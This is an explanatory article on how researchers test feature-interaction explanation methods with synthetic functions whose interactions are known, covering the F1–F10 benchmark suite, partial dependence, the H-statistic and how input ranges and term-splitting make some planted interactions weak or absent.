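# Testing feature-interaction explanations on functions with known interactions

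## What does it mean for features to interact, and why plant interactions?

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of input features, such as the size and location of a house or the words of a film review, and returns a prediction. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are too big for anyone to see how they combine their inputs, so researchers have built explanation methods that summarise what drives the output. The most popular methods give each feature a separate score. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, point out that these scores miss effects that features have only in combination. In their example, the words "not good" together make a review negative in a way that separate scores for "not" and "good" cannot express. Such a joint effect is called a feature interaction,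 and a smaller family of explanation methods tries to find and measure these interactions.

The idea of interaction is much older than machine learning. In the 1840s John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran factorial experiments, which include every combination of the treatments, at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs could reveal interactions, and his two-way analysis of variance gave experimenters a test for them. Those experimenters wanted to learn about crops, whereas people who use explanation methods often want to learn about a model, and much of the difficulty in testing the methods comes from that difference.

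### Four predictions

The smallest case has two features with two values each. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses a model that predicts house prices:

| Location | Size | Prediction, no interaction | Prediction, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
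| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

Without the interaction, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 to the price of a house of either size. These are main effects, the parts of the function that depend on one feature alone. A constant of 150,000 plus the two main effects reproduces all four predictions. With the interaction, a big house costs 200,000 more than a small one in a good location but 100,000 more in a bad one, and no sum of a location effect and a size effect can produce that difference.

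The second difference puts a number on the departure. Write 1 for good and for big, 0 for bad and for small, with location first. Then

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

is the effect of size in a good location minus its effect in a bad one. Without the interaction it comes to 300,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 0, and with it to 100,000.

The four predictions determine whether the second difference is zero, but how to divide them between main effects and interaction is partly a convention. Molnar assigns the whole 100,000 to one cell, the big house in the good location. Someone who measures every effect from the average of the same four predictions, weighted equally, gets an interaction of plus or minus 25,000 in every cell, and the main effect of size grows from 100,000 to 150,000. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use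 the logical functions AND and OR to show how badly this freedom can mislead. The two look like different kinds of interaction, but once the main effects have taken everything they can explain, what remains of each is the same pattern, equal in size and opposite in sign. They therefore define the interaction as the variation that no smaller set of features can account for. This definition determines the split only once a distribution of the inputs is chosen.

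### The general definition

Under the standard definition for functions of many features, two features do not interact if the function equals the sum of one function that ignores the first feature and another that ignores the second (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008, *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*). More generally, a group of features interacts if the function does not equal any sum of functions that each ignore at least one feature in the group. The order of the interaction is the number of features in the group, and higher-order means three or more.

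Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, illustrate it with

x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4).

The product term makes features 1 and 2 interact. The sine term cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of its three inputs, so features 2, 3 and 4 form a three-way interaction. Feature 1 does not interact with feature 3 or feature 4 because it never appears in the same term as either.

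The sine's three-way interaction also implies pairwise interactions between features 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. If features 2 and 3 did not interact, the function would be a sum of one part without x2 and one part without x3. Each part would leave out a member of the group {2, 3, 4}, so there could be no three-way interaction. The same argument works for any group, so a search can skip every triple that contains a pair that does not interact. The converse is false. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, in which all three pairs interact but there is no three-way interaction, because each product leaves one feature out.

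Interaction also differs from correlation: it concerns how a function uses two inputs, not how the inputs vary together in the data. The distribution of the inputs still affects how much of a term counts as interaction. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes that a product x1x2 is a pure interaction only when the two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. If they are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, all of the product's variance is interaction. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, main effects explain six sevenths of it. A benchmark designer therefore has to choose the input distribution as well as the formula to determine how much interaction there is to find.

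### Partial dependence, and one score or many

A model with fifty features has no single two-way table for features 3 and 7, since the prediction also depends on the other forty-eight. The usual way round this is partial dependence: set the two features to chosen values in every row of a dataset, leave the other columns alone, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a surface for the pair. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, work with small tables of this kind. In one of them x1 takes three values and x2 takes two:

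| | Prediction, x2 = 0 | Prediction, x2 = 1 | Interaction part, x2 = 0 | Interaction part, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| x1 = 3 | 70 | 130 | −13.3 | +13.3 |

Each residual in the right-hand columns is the original cell value minus its row mean and column mean, plus the overall mean. For the bottom right cell, that is 130 − 100 − 120 + 103.3 = 13.3. Subtracting the row and column means removes the effects x1 and x2 have on their own, leaving only the interaction. If the 130 were 90, raising x2 would add 20 in every row and all six residuals would be zero.

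*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses the same idea to define the best-known interaction score, the H-statistic. This score is the share of the surface's variation that the two single-feature curves cannot reproduce.

The averaging can hide interactions. In the function x1x2x3, where x3 is independent of the others and averages zero, features 1 and 2 interact by the general definition. But their partial-dependence surface is flat, because the positive and negative values of x3 cancel. Whether this pair interacts therefore depends on which accepted definition a researcher uses.

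The H-statistic gives one number for a pair of features, computed over all the data, to describe the whole model. Other methods score an interaction within a single prediction. For two features, *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) needs the model's output at only four corner points, which mix values from the input under study with values from a reference input. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, does much the same with many reference rows, taking the second difference against each one and averaging the results. The Shapley interaction indices, covered in a later section, average such differences over many sets of other features as well.

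Interaction scores for single predictions can surprise people used to whole-model scores. For a term c·x1·x2 with independent inputs, Oh derives an expected score of c times (x1 − its mean) times (x2 − its mean). The score is zero for any input where either feature equals its mean, even though the pair interacts in the model. If c is negative, the score is positive wherever one feature is above its mean and the other is below.

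A score also doesn't show how the features combine. Oh compares two cases in which each feature is high in half of the reference rows. An OR function with both inputs high gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. An AND function with one input high and the other low also gives 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the first case, either high feature would have been enough to produce the output of 1, while in the second, the low feature keeps the high one from having any effect.

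### From formula to explanation

When a method examines a trained network and reports that features 4 and 9 interact, researchers have no list of true interactions to check this against. So they plant interactions by writing a formula whose interactions they know and testing whether the method finds them. The most common choice is the F1–F10 suite, a set of ten such formulas that many papers use.

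Friedman and Popescu give an example of the full procedure. Their formula has a three-way interaction among features 1, 2 and 3, a two-way interaction between features 4 and 5, and separate effects for features 6, 7 and 8. They drew 5,000 rows with 100 features, 92 of them irrelevant, and added noise with half the standard deviation of the signal. They then fitted a rule-based model, computed its H-statistics, and compared these with the values the statistics take when a formula has no interactions. They found both planted interactions and no evidence of others. They add that real targets seldom divide so sharply into strong interactions and none.

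The test went from a generating function to a sample of data, then to a fitted model, and finally to an explanation. Errors can arise at each stage.

The formula used to generate the data can look as if it contains an interaction when it doesn't. For example, log(x1x2) has no interaction even though both features appear in the same term, because it equals log x1 + log x2, a sum of main effects. Other planted interactions are real but too small to matter over the range of the inputs.

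A finite, noisy sample may hold too little evidence of a weak interaction. Correlated features are a bigger problem. If x2 is nearly a copy of x1, the main effect x1² and the interaction x1x2 are hard to tell apart in the data, and Friedman and Popescu warn that even a very accurate model may then contain interactions that are absent from the formula that generated the data. Correlation can also hide a real interaction. Sorokina and colleagues explain that when several features carry the same information, a model can spread one strong interaction over all of them in portions too small to detect.

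A fitted model only approximates the function it was trained on. Gao and Sun observe that models fit noise along with the signal, so almost any pair of features interacts slightly after training, including pairs that have no interaction in the data. Tsang, Cheng and Liu found it useful to add a small separate network for each feature, because a plain network can represent main effects as spurious interactions. A model can also fail to learn a planted interaction.

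The explanation method may be wrong about a planted interaction because it estimates its score from too few rows or uses a definition under which the planted pair does not count as an interaction. It may also query the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, where the model had no examples to learn from.

A wrong final list does not by itself show which step failed. Oh therefore runs every synthetic test twice, once on the formula itself, without training a model, and once on models fitted to noisy samples. Errors in the first run come from the explanation method.

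### True to the model or true to the data

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not it is right about the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation in words can be objectively correct about a task and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the same answer in a different way.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that explaining a model and explaining the data can require different scores for single features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, without using body mass index. They then scored the features with two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. One version gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for the model. The other gave it some credit because it correlates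 with features the model does use. Such credit would mislead a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them. It can help a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the second version recovered more of the causal genes than the first.

Every test with planted interactions scores the explanation method against the generating function, but the method usually has access only to the fitted model. If the model has learned an interaction that nobody planted, a faithful method reports it and loses points. If the model has missed a planted interaction, a method that reports it anyway gains points for an unfaithful explanation. The score measures faithfulness only when the fitted model closely matches the generating function.

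A real network has no agreed list of the interactions that count, so there is no answer key for checking an explanation. This is true even though its weights are available, anyone can run it on any input, and the second difference for two features can be computed exactly, given an input and a reference. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that features can interact in a feedforward network only if their paths meet at some hidden unit, but the weights of a trained network are mostly nonzero, so by that test every feature may interact with every other. With fifty features, that allows 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Shortening the list requires choosing a threshold, a reference distribution and a definition of interaction, none of which comes with the network.

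With real data, researchers fall back on indirect checks. Sorokina and colleagues found that time and location interacted in records of bird abundance, and saw a possible explanation in an eye disease that was spreading from the northeastern United States in those years. Gao and Sun add the selected pairs to a simple additive model and measure how well it predicts new data. Both checks are more about the data than about what the original model computes. Other checks aim at faithfulness itself, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls them proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three such criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders.

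## Which test functions are used?

The formula that researchers now call F1 is older than the suite it belongs to. Giles Hooker used it in 2004, in a paper on finding additive structure in black-box functions. Sorokina and colleagues reused it in 2008 to test a method based on regression trees. Tsang and colleagues, who later put it at the head of their suite, name one more earlier user: Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). Caruana is an author of both the 2008 and the 2013 paper, and Hooker is an author of the 2013 one, so the formula spent its first decade among people who worked together. That may be part of why it became standard. It reads

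π^(x1x2)·√(2x3) − arcsin(x4) + log(x3 + x5) − (x9/x10)·√(x7/x8) − x2x7.

The first term of F1 makes features 1, 2 and 3 interact, because it multiplies a function of x1x2 by a function of x3. The arcsine is a main effect of feature 4. The logarithm makes features 3 and 5 interact, but only because it contains a sum. The logarithm of a product, such as log(x1²x3) in an example by Lou and colleagues, would add only main effects. The fraction and the root together make features 7, 8, 9 and 10 interact. The last product makes features 2 and 7 interact, and feature 6 does not appear in the function.

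Sorokina and colleagues drew features 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 uniformly between 0 and 1, and features 4, 5, 8 and 10 between 0.6 and 1. They used 1,000 rows each for training, validation and testing. The narrower range keeps the divisors x8 and x10 away from zero, but it limits how much those features can change the output, which makes some of the known interactions weak.

### The ten functions

Tsang and colleagues wrote nine more functions to vary the order, strength, nonlinearity and overlap of the interactions in the suite. For each function, they generated 30,000 rows and split them randomly into equal training, validation and test sets. They kept the old input ranges for F1 and drew every feature in the other nine functions uniformly between −1 and 1.

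In the table below, abs( ) means absolute value, and a group such as {1, 2, 3} means that one term combines those features. The last column gives the number of feature pairs that share a group.

| Function | Formula | Groups | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | π^(x1x2)·√(2x3) − arcsin(x4) + log(x3 + x5) − (x9/x10)·√(x7/x8) − x2x7 | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 5}, {7, 8, 9, 10}, {2, 7} | 11 |
| F2 | π^(x1x2)·√(2abs(x3)) − arcsin(0.5x4) + log(abs(x3 + x5) + 1) + (x9/(1 + abs(x10)))·√(x7/(1 + abs(x8))) − x2x7 | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 5}, {7, 8, 9, 10}, {2, 7} | 11 |
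| F3 | exp(abs(x1 − x2)) + abs(x2x3) − x3^(2abs(x4)) + log(x4² + x5² + x7² + x8²) + x9 + 1/(1 + x10²) | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5, 7, 8} | 9 |
| F4 | F3 + (x1x4)² | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {1, 4}, {4, 5, 7, 8} | 10 |
| F5 | 1/(1 + x1² + x2² + x3²) + √(exp(x4 + x5)) + abs(x6 + x7) + x8x9x10 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, 9, 10} | 8 |
| F6 | exp(abs(x1x2) + 1) − exp(abs(x3 + x4) + 1) + cos(x5 + x6 − x8) + √(x8² + x9² + x10²) | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 8}, {8, 9, 10} | 8 |
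| F7 | (arctan(x1) + arctan(x2))² + max(x3x4 + x6, 0) − 1/(1 + (x4x5x6x7x8)²) + (abs(x7)/(1 + abs(x9)))^5 + the sum of all ten features | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, {7, 9} | 14 |
| F8 | x1x2 + 2^(x3 + x5 + x6) + 2^(x3 + x4 + x5 + x7) + sin(x7·sin(x8 + x9)) + arccos(0.9x10) | {1, 2}, {3, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 5, 7}, {7, 8, 9} | 12 |
| F9 | tanh(x1x2 + x3x4)·√(abs(x5)) + exp(x5 + x6) + log((x6x7x8)² + 1) + x9x10 + 1/(1 + abs(x10)) | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {5, 6}, {6, 7, 8}, {9, 10} | 15 |
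| F10 | sinh(x1 + x2) + arccos(tanh(x3 + x5 + x7)) + cos(x4 + x5) + sec(x7x9) | {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {4, 5}, {7, 9} | 6 |

F2 is F1 rewritten for inputs that can be negative. The absolute values and added ones keep most of the roots, logarithms and fractions well behaved, but the printed formula still takes the square root of x7/(1 + |x8|), which is not a real number when x7 is negative. F3 and F4 have a similar problem with x3 raised to the power 2|x4|, unless x3 is squared first. Anyone who programs these functions has to repair them, and two people may do it differently.

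Some features have only a main effect: feature 4 in F1 and F2, features 9 and 10 in F3 and F4, and feature 10 in F7 and F8. Others have no effect: feature 6 in F1 to F4, feature 7 in F6, and features 6, 8 and 10 in F10. Every pair that includes one of these features is a false pair. These pairs test whether a method wrongly reports interactions for features that have only a main effect or no effect.

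### Splitting terms into pairs

Most methods score pairs of features, but 18 of the 41 groups in the table contain three or more features. Tsang and colleagues follow the two earlier papers in testing a larger group through its pairs, since every pair in the group must interact if the whole group does.

F5 shows how the count works. It has ten features and therefore 45 possible pairs.

- The fraction 1/(1 + x1² + x2² + x3²) joins three features, which gives the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3).
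- The root √(exp(x4 + x5)) equals exp(x4/2) times exp(x5/2). It is a product in disguise, and it gives the pair (4, 5).
- The term |x6 + x7| gives the pair (6, 7). Its second difference between the corners −1 and 1 is 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4.
- The product x8x9x10 gives (8, 9), (8, 10) and (9, 10).

F5 therefore has eight true pairs and 37 false ones. Without the absolute value bars around x6 + x7, that term would be a sum of two main effects, so a copy of the formula that omits the bars has only seven true pairs. Each feature of F5 belongs to exactly one group, so the two features in a false pair each interact with some other feature but not with each other.

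A group of k features yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so large terms carry a lot of weight. The ten functions have 104 true pairs in total, and 81 of these come from groups of three or more features. In F9, a single term supplies ten of the fifteen true pairs, so detecting or missing that term changes a method's count of correct pairs by ten. Gao and Sun measured the strength of each pair and found that splitting groups into pairs also produces most of the suite's weakest ones.

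The pair labels also omit an interaction's order, which is the number of variables that interact. The functions x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 and x1x2x3 have the same three interacting pairs, but only the second has a three-way interaction. A pairwise test does not penalize a method that cannot tell these functions apart.

When Tsang and colleagues test higher-order detection, they count only the full groups, not their subsets, so F5 has four true interactions in that test rather than eight. For another experiment, they borrowed a procedure that plants products of up to five features among 200 but doesn't label every subset of a planted product as a true interaction. A method that reports one of the unlabeled subsets is therefore marked wrong, even though that subset is an interaction under the general definition.

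### Short functions with one difficulty each

Every function in the suite mixes several kinds of term, so no one can tell what went wrong from a low score on F7, for example. Oh uses shorter functions that each isolate one difficulty. They have eight inputs, which are nearly always independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the models train on 3,000 rows.

The simplest function is x1 + x2 + 5x3x4, where x3 and x4 interact and x1 and x2 have main effects that a method might combine by mistake. Another function contains two separate products, so a method has to find both and keep them separate.

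Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is high and 0 otherwise, and Oh adds 0.5x3 to it. It is harder because neither input has a main effect if each is high half of the time. Raising x1 increases the output in half of the rows and decreases it equally in the other half. The second difference is still 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. A search that first keeps only the features with strong main effects, and then looks for interactions among them, would discard both exclusive-or inputs before testing them for an interaction.

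The three-way product 10x1x2x3 tests how a pairwise method handles a higher-order interaction. The result depends on the input range. With inputs between 0 and 1, x3 averages one half, so averaging over it leaves 5x1x2, a clear interaction between features 1 and 2. F5 also contains a three-way product, x8x9x10, but its inputs average zero, so partial dependence shows no interaction for any of its three pairs.

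Oh also includes a function that equals 4x1x2 when x5 is above 0.5, and x1 otherwise. For the whole function, this is a three-way interaction of features 1, 2 and 5, but for a single prediction the interaction depends on the row. Features 1 and 2 do not interact where x5 is 0.5 or below and stays there during the comparison. This makes the function useful for testing methods that explain one prediction at a time, since a method that reported the same pair everywhere would be wrong in half of the rows.

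Another set of functions tests whether a method can identify how a feature acts, as well as which feature it acts with. One equals 3x1 when x2 is above 0.5 and zero otherwise, so x2 acts as a gate. Another is 2x1 − 3x1x2. Raising x1 by one unit adds 0.5 to the output when x2 is at its average of 0.5, but subtracts 0.4 when x2 is 0.8. Oh therefore labels feature 1 as "reversed" in the rows where x2 exceeds 0.8. The answer key for these functions consists of labels for particular rows, which a list of interacting feature pairs could not provide.

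Some tests of Shapley interaction indices use a synthetic cooperative game, which has no input values and assigns an output directly to each set of features. Purely additive functions and functions with correlated inputs test whether methods report interactions that are not in the function.

### Sparse sums and large searches

In a typical application most pairs of features probably do not matter much, and several designs imitate this by hiding a few simple interactions among many candidates. Gao and Sun's sparse design, which numbers its features from 0, is

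1.5x0x1 + x2x3 + 0.75x4x5 + sin(x6) + 0.5x7² + 0.5x8.

The inputs are independent and standard normal. Gao and Sun generate 20,000 rows with 10, 30 or 50 features, and all features beyond the first nine are irrelevant. The three coefficients give the planted pairs different strengths. Because the inputs have mean zero, each product is pure interaction, and its variance is the square of its coefficient. These variances are 2.25, 1 and 0.56, while the three main effects have a combined variance of about 1.2. Interactions therefore make up roughly three quarters of the signal's variance, and even the weakest product makes up 11 per cent.

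Friedman's benchmark, which Gao and Sun also use, reverses that balance. Its best-known version is

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5,

with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and usually five irrelevant features besides. It has one true pair, (1, 2), surrounded by substantial main effects, one of them curved. A method has to find the pair without turning the curve in x3 or the steep line in x4 into an interaction.

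The largest search uses a quadratic function with 1,000 features, which Tsang and colleagues took from earlier work on sparse models. The target is a weighted sum of the features and of products of features, plus noise. The weights on the products come from five randomly drawn lists, each with nonzero values for 2 per cent of the features, or about 20. Each list contributes the square of a weighted sum of its 20 features, which contains a product for every pair of them. That gives 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs per list and 950 in total, among 499,500 candidates. The data has 10,000 rows, so there are about fifty candidate pairs for every row. All the interactions are ordinary products, so the difficulty comes from the number of candidates rather than the form of the interactions.

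Tsang and colleagues also tried a version with class labels as the target, 200 features and 73 true pairs. With class labels, unlike with a numerical target, the designer has to decide whether "no interaction" refers to the score or to the probability. A logistic model converts the score into a probability, and a score that is a plain sum of main effects is no longer a sum after that conversion.

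### Irrelevant features, noise, main effects and overlap

Adding irrelevant features is the simplest way to make a test harder, because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features while the number of pairs that interact stays fixed.

| Design | Features | Candidate pairs | True pairs | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5, Tsang and colleagues | 10 | 45 | 8 | 18% |
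| F5, Gao and Sun | 30 | 435 | 8 | 1.8% |
| Sparse sum of products, largest version | 50 | 1,225 | 3 | 0.24% |
| Class labels | 200 | 19,900 | 73 | 0.37% |
| Quadratic function | 1,000 | 499,500 | 950 | 0.19% |

In the original F5, both features in every false pair affect the output. The 20 extra features in Gao and Sun's version add 390 false pairs, each containing at least one feature that has no effect. A method could be good at rejecting these added pairs but bad at distinguishing features that interact from features that affect the output separately, or the reverse.

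Gao and Sun changed the input range as well as the number of features. They generated F1–F10 with 20,000 rows and inputs between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1, using the code of DIAMOND, a method that compares real features with artificial copies. As the earlier example of x1x2 showed, this change in range turns most of a product's variation into main effects. It also removes the interaction from |x6 + x7|, because the absolute value of a positive sum is the sum itself. Two papers that report results on F1–F10 may therefore have run rather different tests.

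Noise limits how much of the formula a model can learn from a given number of rows. The formulas of F1–F10 contain no noise, and Gao and Sun added none when they reused them, so if a method misses a planted pair, a noisy target is not the cause. To make their data more realistic, Sorokina and colleagues created a second version with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 to 1. Gao and Sun's sparse design is much less noisy, with a signal standard deviation about nine times that of the noise.

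In a separate experiment on the suite, Tsang and colleagues added noise to the input features as well as the target. The target still depends on the original x1, but the model receives only x1 plus an error. More rows average out noise in the target, but they do not recover the original values of x1.

The strength of the main effects matters most when they belong to the interacting features. In the sparse design, features 0 to 5 have only interactions and features 6 to 8 have only main effects, so most of the task is telling the two kinds of feature apart. In F1–F10, the same features often have both, and the main effects can be far larger. In one model that Gao and Sun trained on F4, the main effects of a true pair had up to 112 times the variance of its interaction. Scores that divide the interaction by the pair's total variation, as the H-statistic does, will be low for such a pair even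 if its interaction is large compared with others in the model.

When terms share features, two features can appear to interact when they don't. F3 contains a chain in which feature 1 interacts with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. Features 1 and 3 both interact with 2 but not with each other, so a method that tends to link features that share a partner will get this pair wrong. F4 is F3 plus the term (x1x4)², which makes features 1 and 4 interact and closes the chain into a ring, so any difference between a method's results on F3 and F4 comes from that term.

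The groups overlap more in F7 and F8, where two of them share two features. In F8, the groups {3, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 7} together cover features 3 to 7, and a method that looks for higher-order interactions could easily merge them into one group of five. Pair labels would barely reveal this mistake, because eight of the ten pairs among those features are true and only (4, 6) and (6, 7) are false.

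## Are the planted interactions really there?

The list of true interactions for F1–F10 comes from reading the formulas. Two features count as a true pair if they share a term that does not split into a sum, regardless of how much the term varies or what values the inputs take. Gao and Sun used the formulas to measure how strongly each pair interacts. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 have a strength below 2 per cent, and two of those do not interact at all on the inputs Gao and Sun used.

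For each pair of features, they compute a table of residuals as in the first section, on a grid of 12 values per feature, but they use the formula instead of a trained model. The pair's strength is the root mean square of its residuals divided by the standard deviation of the whole function. In the earlier example, the residuals of 6.7 and 13.3 have a root mean square of 9.4, and the six cells have a standard deviation of 19.7. If that table were the whole function, the pair's strength would be 48 per cent.

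When the inputs are independent, a pair's share of the function's variance is the square of its strength, so a pair with a strength of 2 per cent accounts for 1/2,500 of the variance. The weakest product in Gao and Sun's sparse design has a strength of about a third.

Gao and Sun give only the total of 40, but the count for each function can be worked out from another of their results. Their own method, applied to neural networks, reported every pair above 2 per cent, no pair below it and no false pairs, so the number of pairs it reported for each function is the number above 2 per cent.

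| Function | True pairs | Above 2% | Below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| F2 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| F3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| F4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| F5 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| F6 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| F7 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| F8 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| F9 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| F10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 104 | 64 | 40 |

F6, F7 and F9 hold 28 of the 40 weak pairs. Apart from the two pairs with no interaction, Gao and Sun trace all of them to the splitting of higher-order terms. The clearest case is the term −1/(1 + (x4x5x6x7x8)²) in F7. The squared product averages (1/3)⁵, about 0.004, whether the inputs run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. The term is therefore almost always close to −1, yet it supplies ten of F7's fourteen true pairs. Tsang and colleagues found that every method they compared did poorly on F7, and this term is a likely reason.

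A pair can also be weak because another term in the formula is large. On inputs between 0 and 1, the term exp(|x3 + x4| + 1) accounts for most of the variance of F6, so the pair (5, 6), from cos(x5 + x6 − x8), has a strength of about 1.9 per cent. If the exponential term were half as large, the pair's strength would be about 3.5 per cent, with no change to features 5 and 6.

### When the range removes the kink

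Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, the paper that introduced DIAMOND, changed the input range to between 0 and 1 but kept the old way of listing true pairs. They nevertheless describe their tests as following the settings of Tsang and colleagues. (Taken literally for F1, which divides by x10, this range gives a function with no finite standard deviation, so the strengths in F1 presumably rest on some narrower range.)

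The change of range matters most for terms whose interaction comes from a kink. In F5, the term |x6 + x7| has a kink where x6 + x7 changes sign. On inputs from 0 to 1 the sum is never negative, so the term is just x6 + x7. Features 6 and 7 appear together nowhere else in F5, so they do not interact on these inputs.

F7 has the same problem with max(x3x4 + x6, 0). Fix x4 at 1 and move the other two features between −1 and 1. The term is 2 when both are high and 0 at the other three corners, which gives a second difference of 2. On inputs from 0 to 1, the quantity inside the brackets is never negative, and

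max(x3x4 + x6, 0) = x3x4 + x6.

Features 3 and 4 still interact through the product, but feature 6 no longer interacts with either of them in this term. Features 3 and 6 share no other term, so their effects become additive. Features 4 and 6 still interact weakly through the five-feature term.

Gao and Sun do not name their two additive pairs, but their results for each function fit (6, 7) and (3, 6) well. If one of the eight pairs labelled as interacting in F5 does not interact, a method that finds every real interaction should recover 7/8 of the labelled pairs, or 0.88. Four of the eight set-ups they ran score exactly 0.88 on F5, and none scores higher. Two of these four return 17 and 24 pairs on average, most of them false, and still miss one of the eight. On F7 the maximum should be 13/14, or 0.93. The best score, from a search that returned 20 pairs, is also 0.93.

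An empty label lowers a faithful method's score. It can also raise the score of a method that wrongly reports (6, 7), because that report counts as a correct discovery.

The range matters in the same way inside a neural network. Many networks consist of units that compute max(w1x1 + w2x2, 0), and such a unit creates an interaction only if the weighted sum changes sign within the data. Tsang and colleagues measured a unit's interaction by fitting the best quadratic approximation and taking the coefficient of x1x2. When both weights are 1, their formula gives 0.6 for inputs from −1 to 1. Widening the range to −2 to 2 halves the coefficient to 0.3, and restricting the inputs to positive values makes it zero. The halving is partly due to the choice of measure, because the unit's output grows with its inputs and the interaction accounts for the same share of the output's variation on both symmetric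 ranges.

An interaction can also nearly disappear without a change of range. F6 contains √(x8² + x9² + x10²). Tsang and colleagues point out that when one of the three features is close to −1 or 1, this root is close to a sum of parabolas. With x10 at 1, raising either x8 or x9 from 0 to 1 adds 0.41, and raising both adds 0.73 instead of 0.83. The second difference is therefore only −0.10, compared with −0.59 when x10 is 0. When they trained a network with a small separate subnetwork for each feature, the subnetworks for features 8, 9 and 10 learned the three parabolas as main effects. As a result, most of the interaction never reached the part of the model where the method looks for interactions.

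### Present in every slice, absent on average

The last term of F5 is x8x9x10. If x10 is fixed at 0.5, the term becomes 0.5x8x9, and its second difference over the corners −1 and 1 is 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If x10 is fixed at −0.5, the second difference is −2. Features 8 and 9 therefore interact at every value of x10 except zero. But on independent inputs from −1 to 1, the interactions average to zero over x10, so partial dependence shows no interaction for this pair.

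With inputs from 0 to 1 they no longer cancel, and the pair has a strength of about 7 per cent of F5's standard deviation. The shares of the product's own variance show how much the range changes what there is to find:

| Part of x8x9x10 | Inputs −1 to 1 | Inputs 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three main effects | 0% | 73% |
| Three pairs | 0% | 24% |
| Three-way interaction | 100% | 3% |

Other functions have the same problem as F5. F9 contains tanh(x1x2 + x3x4)·√|x5|, which accounts for ten of its true pairs. The averaged surface for features 1 and 3 is the average over features 2, 4 and 5. Reversing the signs of x2 and x4 reverses the sign of the whole term, and on symmetric inputs both signs are equally likely, so the average is zero for every x1 and x3. The same argument applies to every pair in the group except (1, 2) and (3, 4), so eight of the ten pairs disappear. F2 loses three pairs because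 x9, which averages zero, multiplies its four-feature term, and F8 loses (8, 9).

In all, 15 of the 104 true pairs have no averaged interaction on the original input ranges. Under the general definition, which depends only on whether the function splits into a sum, all 104 interact on those ranges. On inputs from 0 to 1 the cancellations stop, and under either definition every pair interacts except (6, 7) in F5 and (3, 6) in F7. A list of true pairs should therefore state the input distribution and the definition of interaction.

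Two methods can disagree about whether a pair of features interacts without either being wrong about the function, because they define interaction differently. Tsang and colleagues included the H-statistic, which works from averaged surfaces, among their baselines. Three of the eight true pairs in F5 have an H-statistic of zero in the formula itself, so even an exact calculation would miss them. Gao and Sun acknowledge the same limit in their own method and classify such pairs as non-interacting in their theory. A method that explains single predictions, however, should report (8, 9) for nearly every row, with a sign that depends on x10.

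People also use "interaction" more loosely outside synthetic tests. When DIAMOND paired fruit-fly proteins that had no known direct link, Chen and colleagues explained some of the pairs by other proteins that interact with both. They consider these indirect links non-additive interactions too, though less interesting ones. The benchmark does not count such links, such as the one between features 1 and 3 in F3.

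### Counting only the stronger pairs

To correct for this, Gao and Sun calculate power over only the 64 pairs above 2 per cent. Averaged over the ten functions, their own method finds 62 per cent of all the true pairs and 91 per cent of the stronger ones when applied to boosted trees. When applied to neural networks, it finds 66 per cent of all the true pairs and 100 per cent of the stronger ones. DIAMOND's power rises from about 30 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent.

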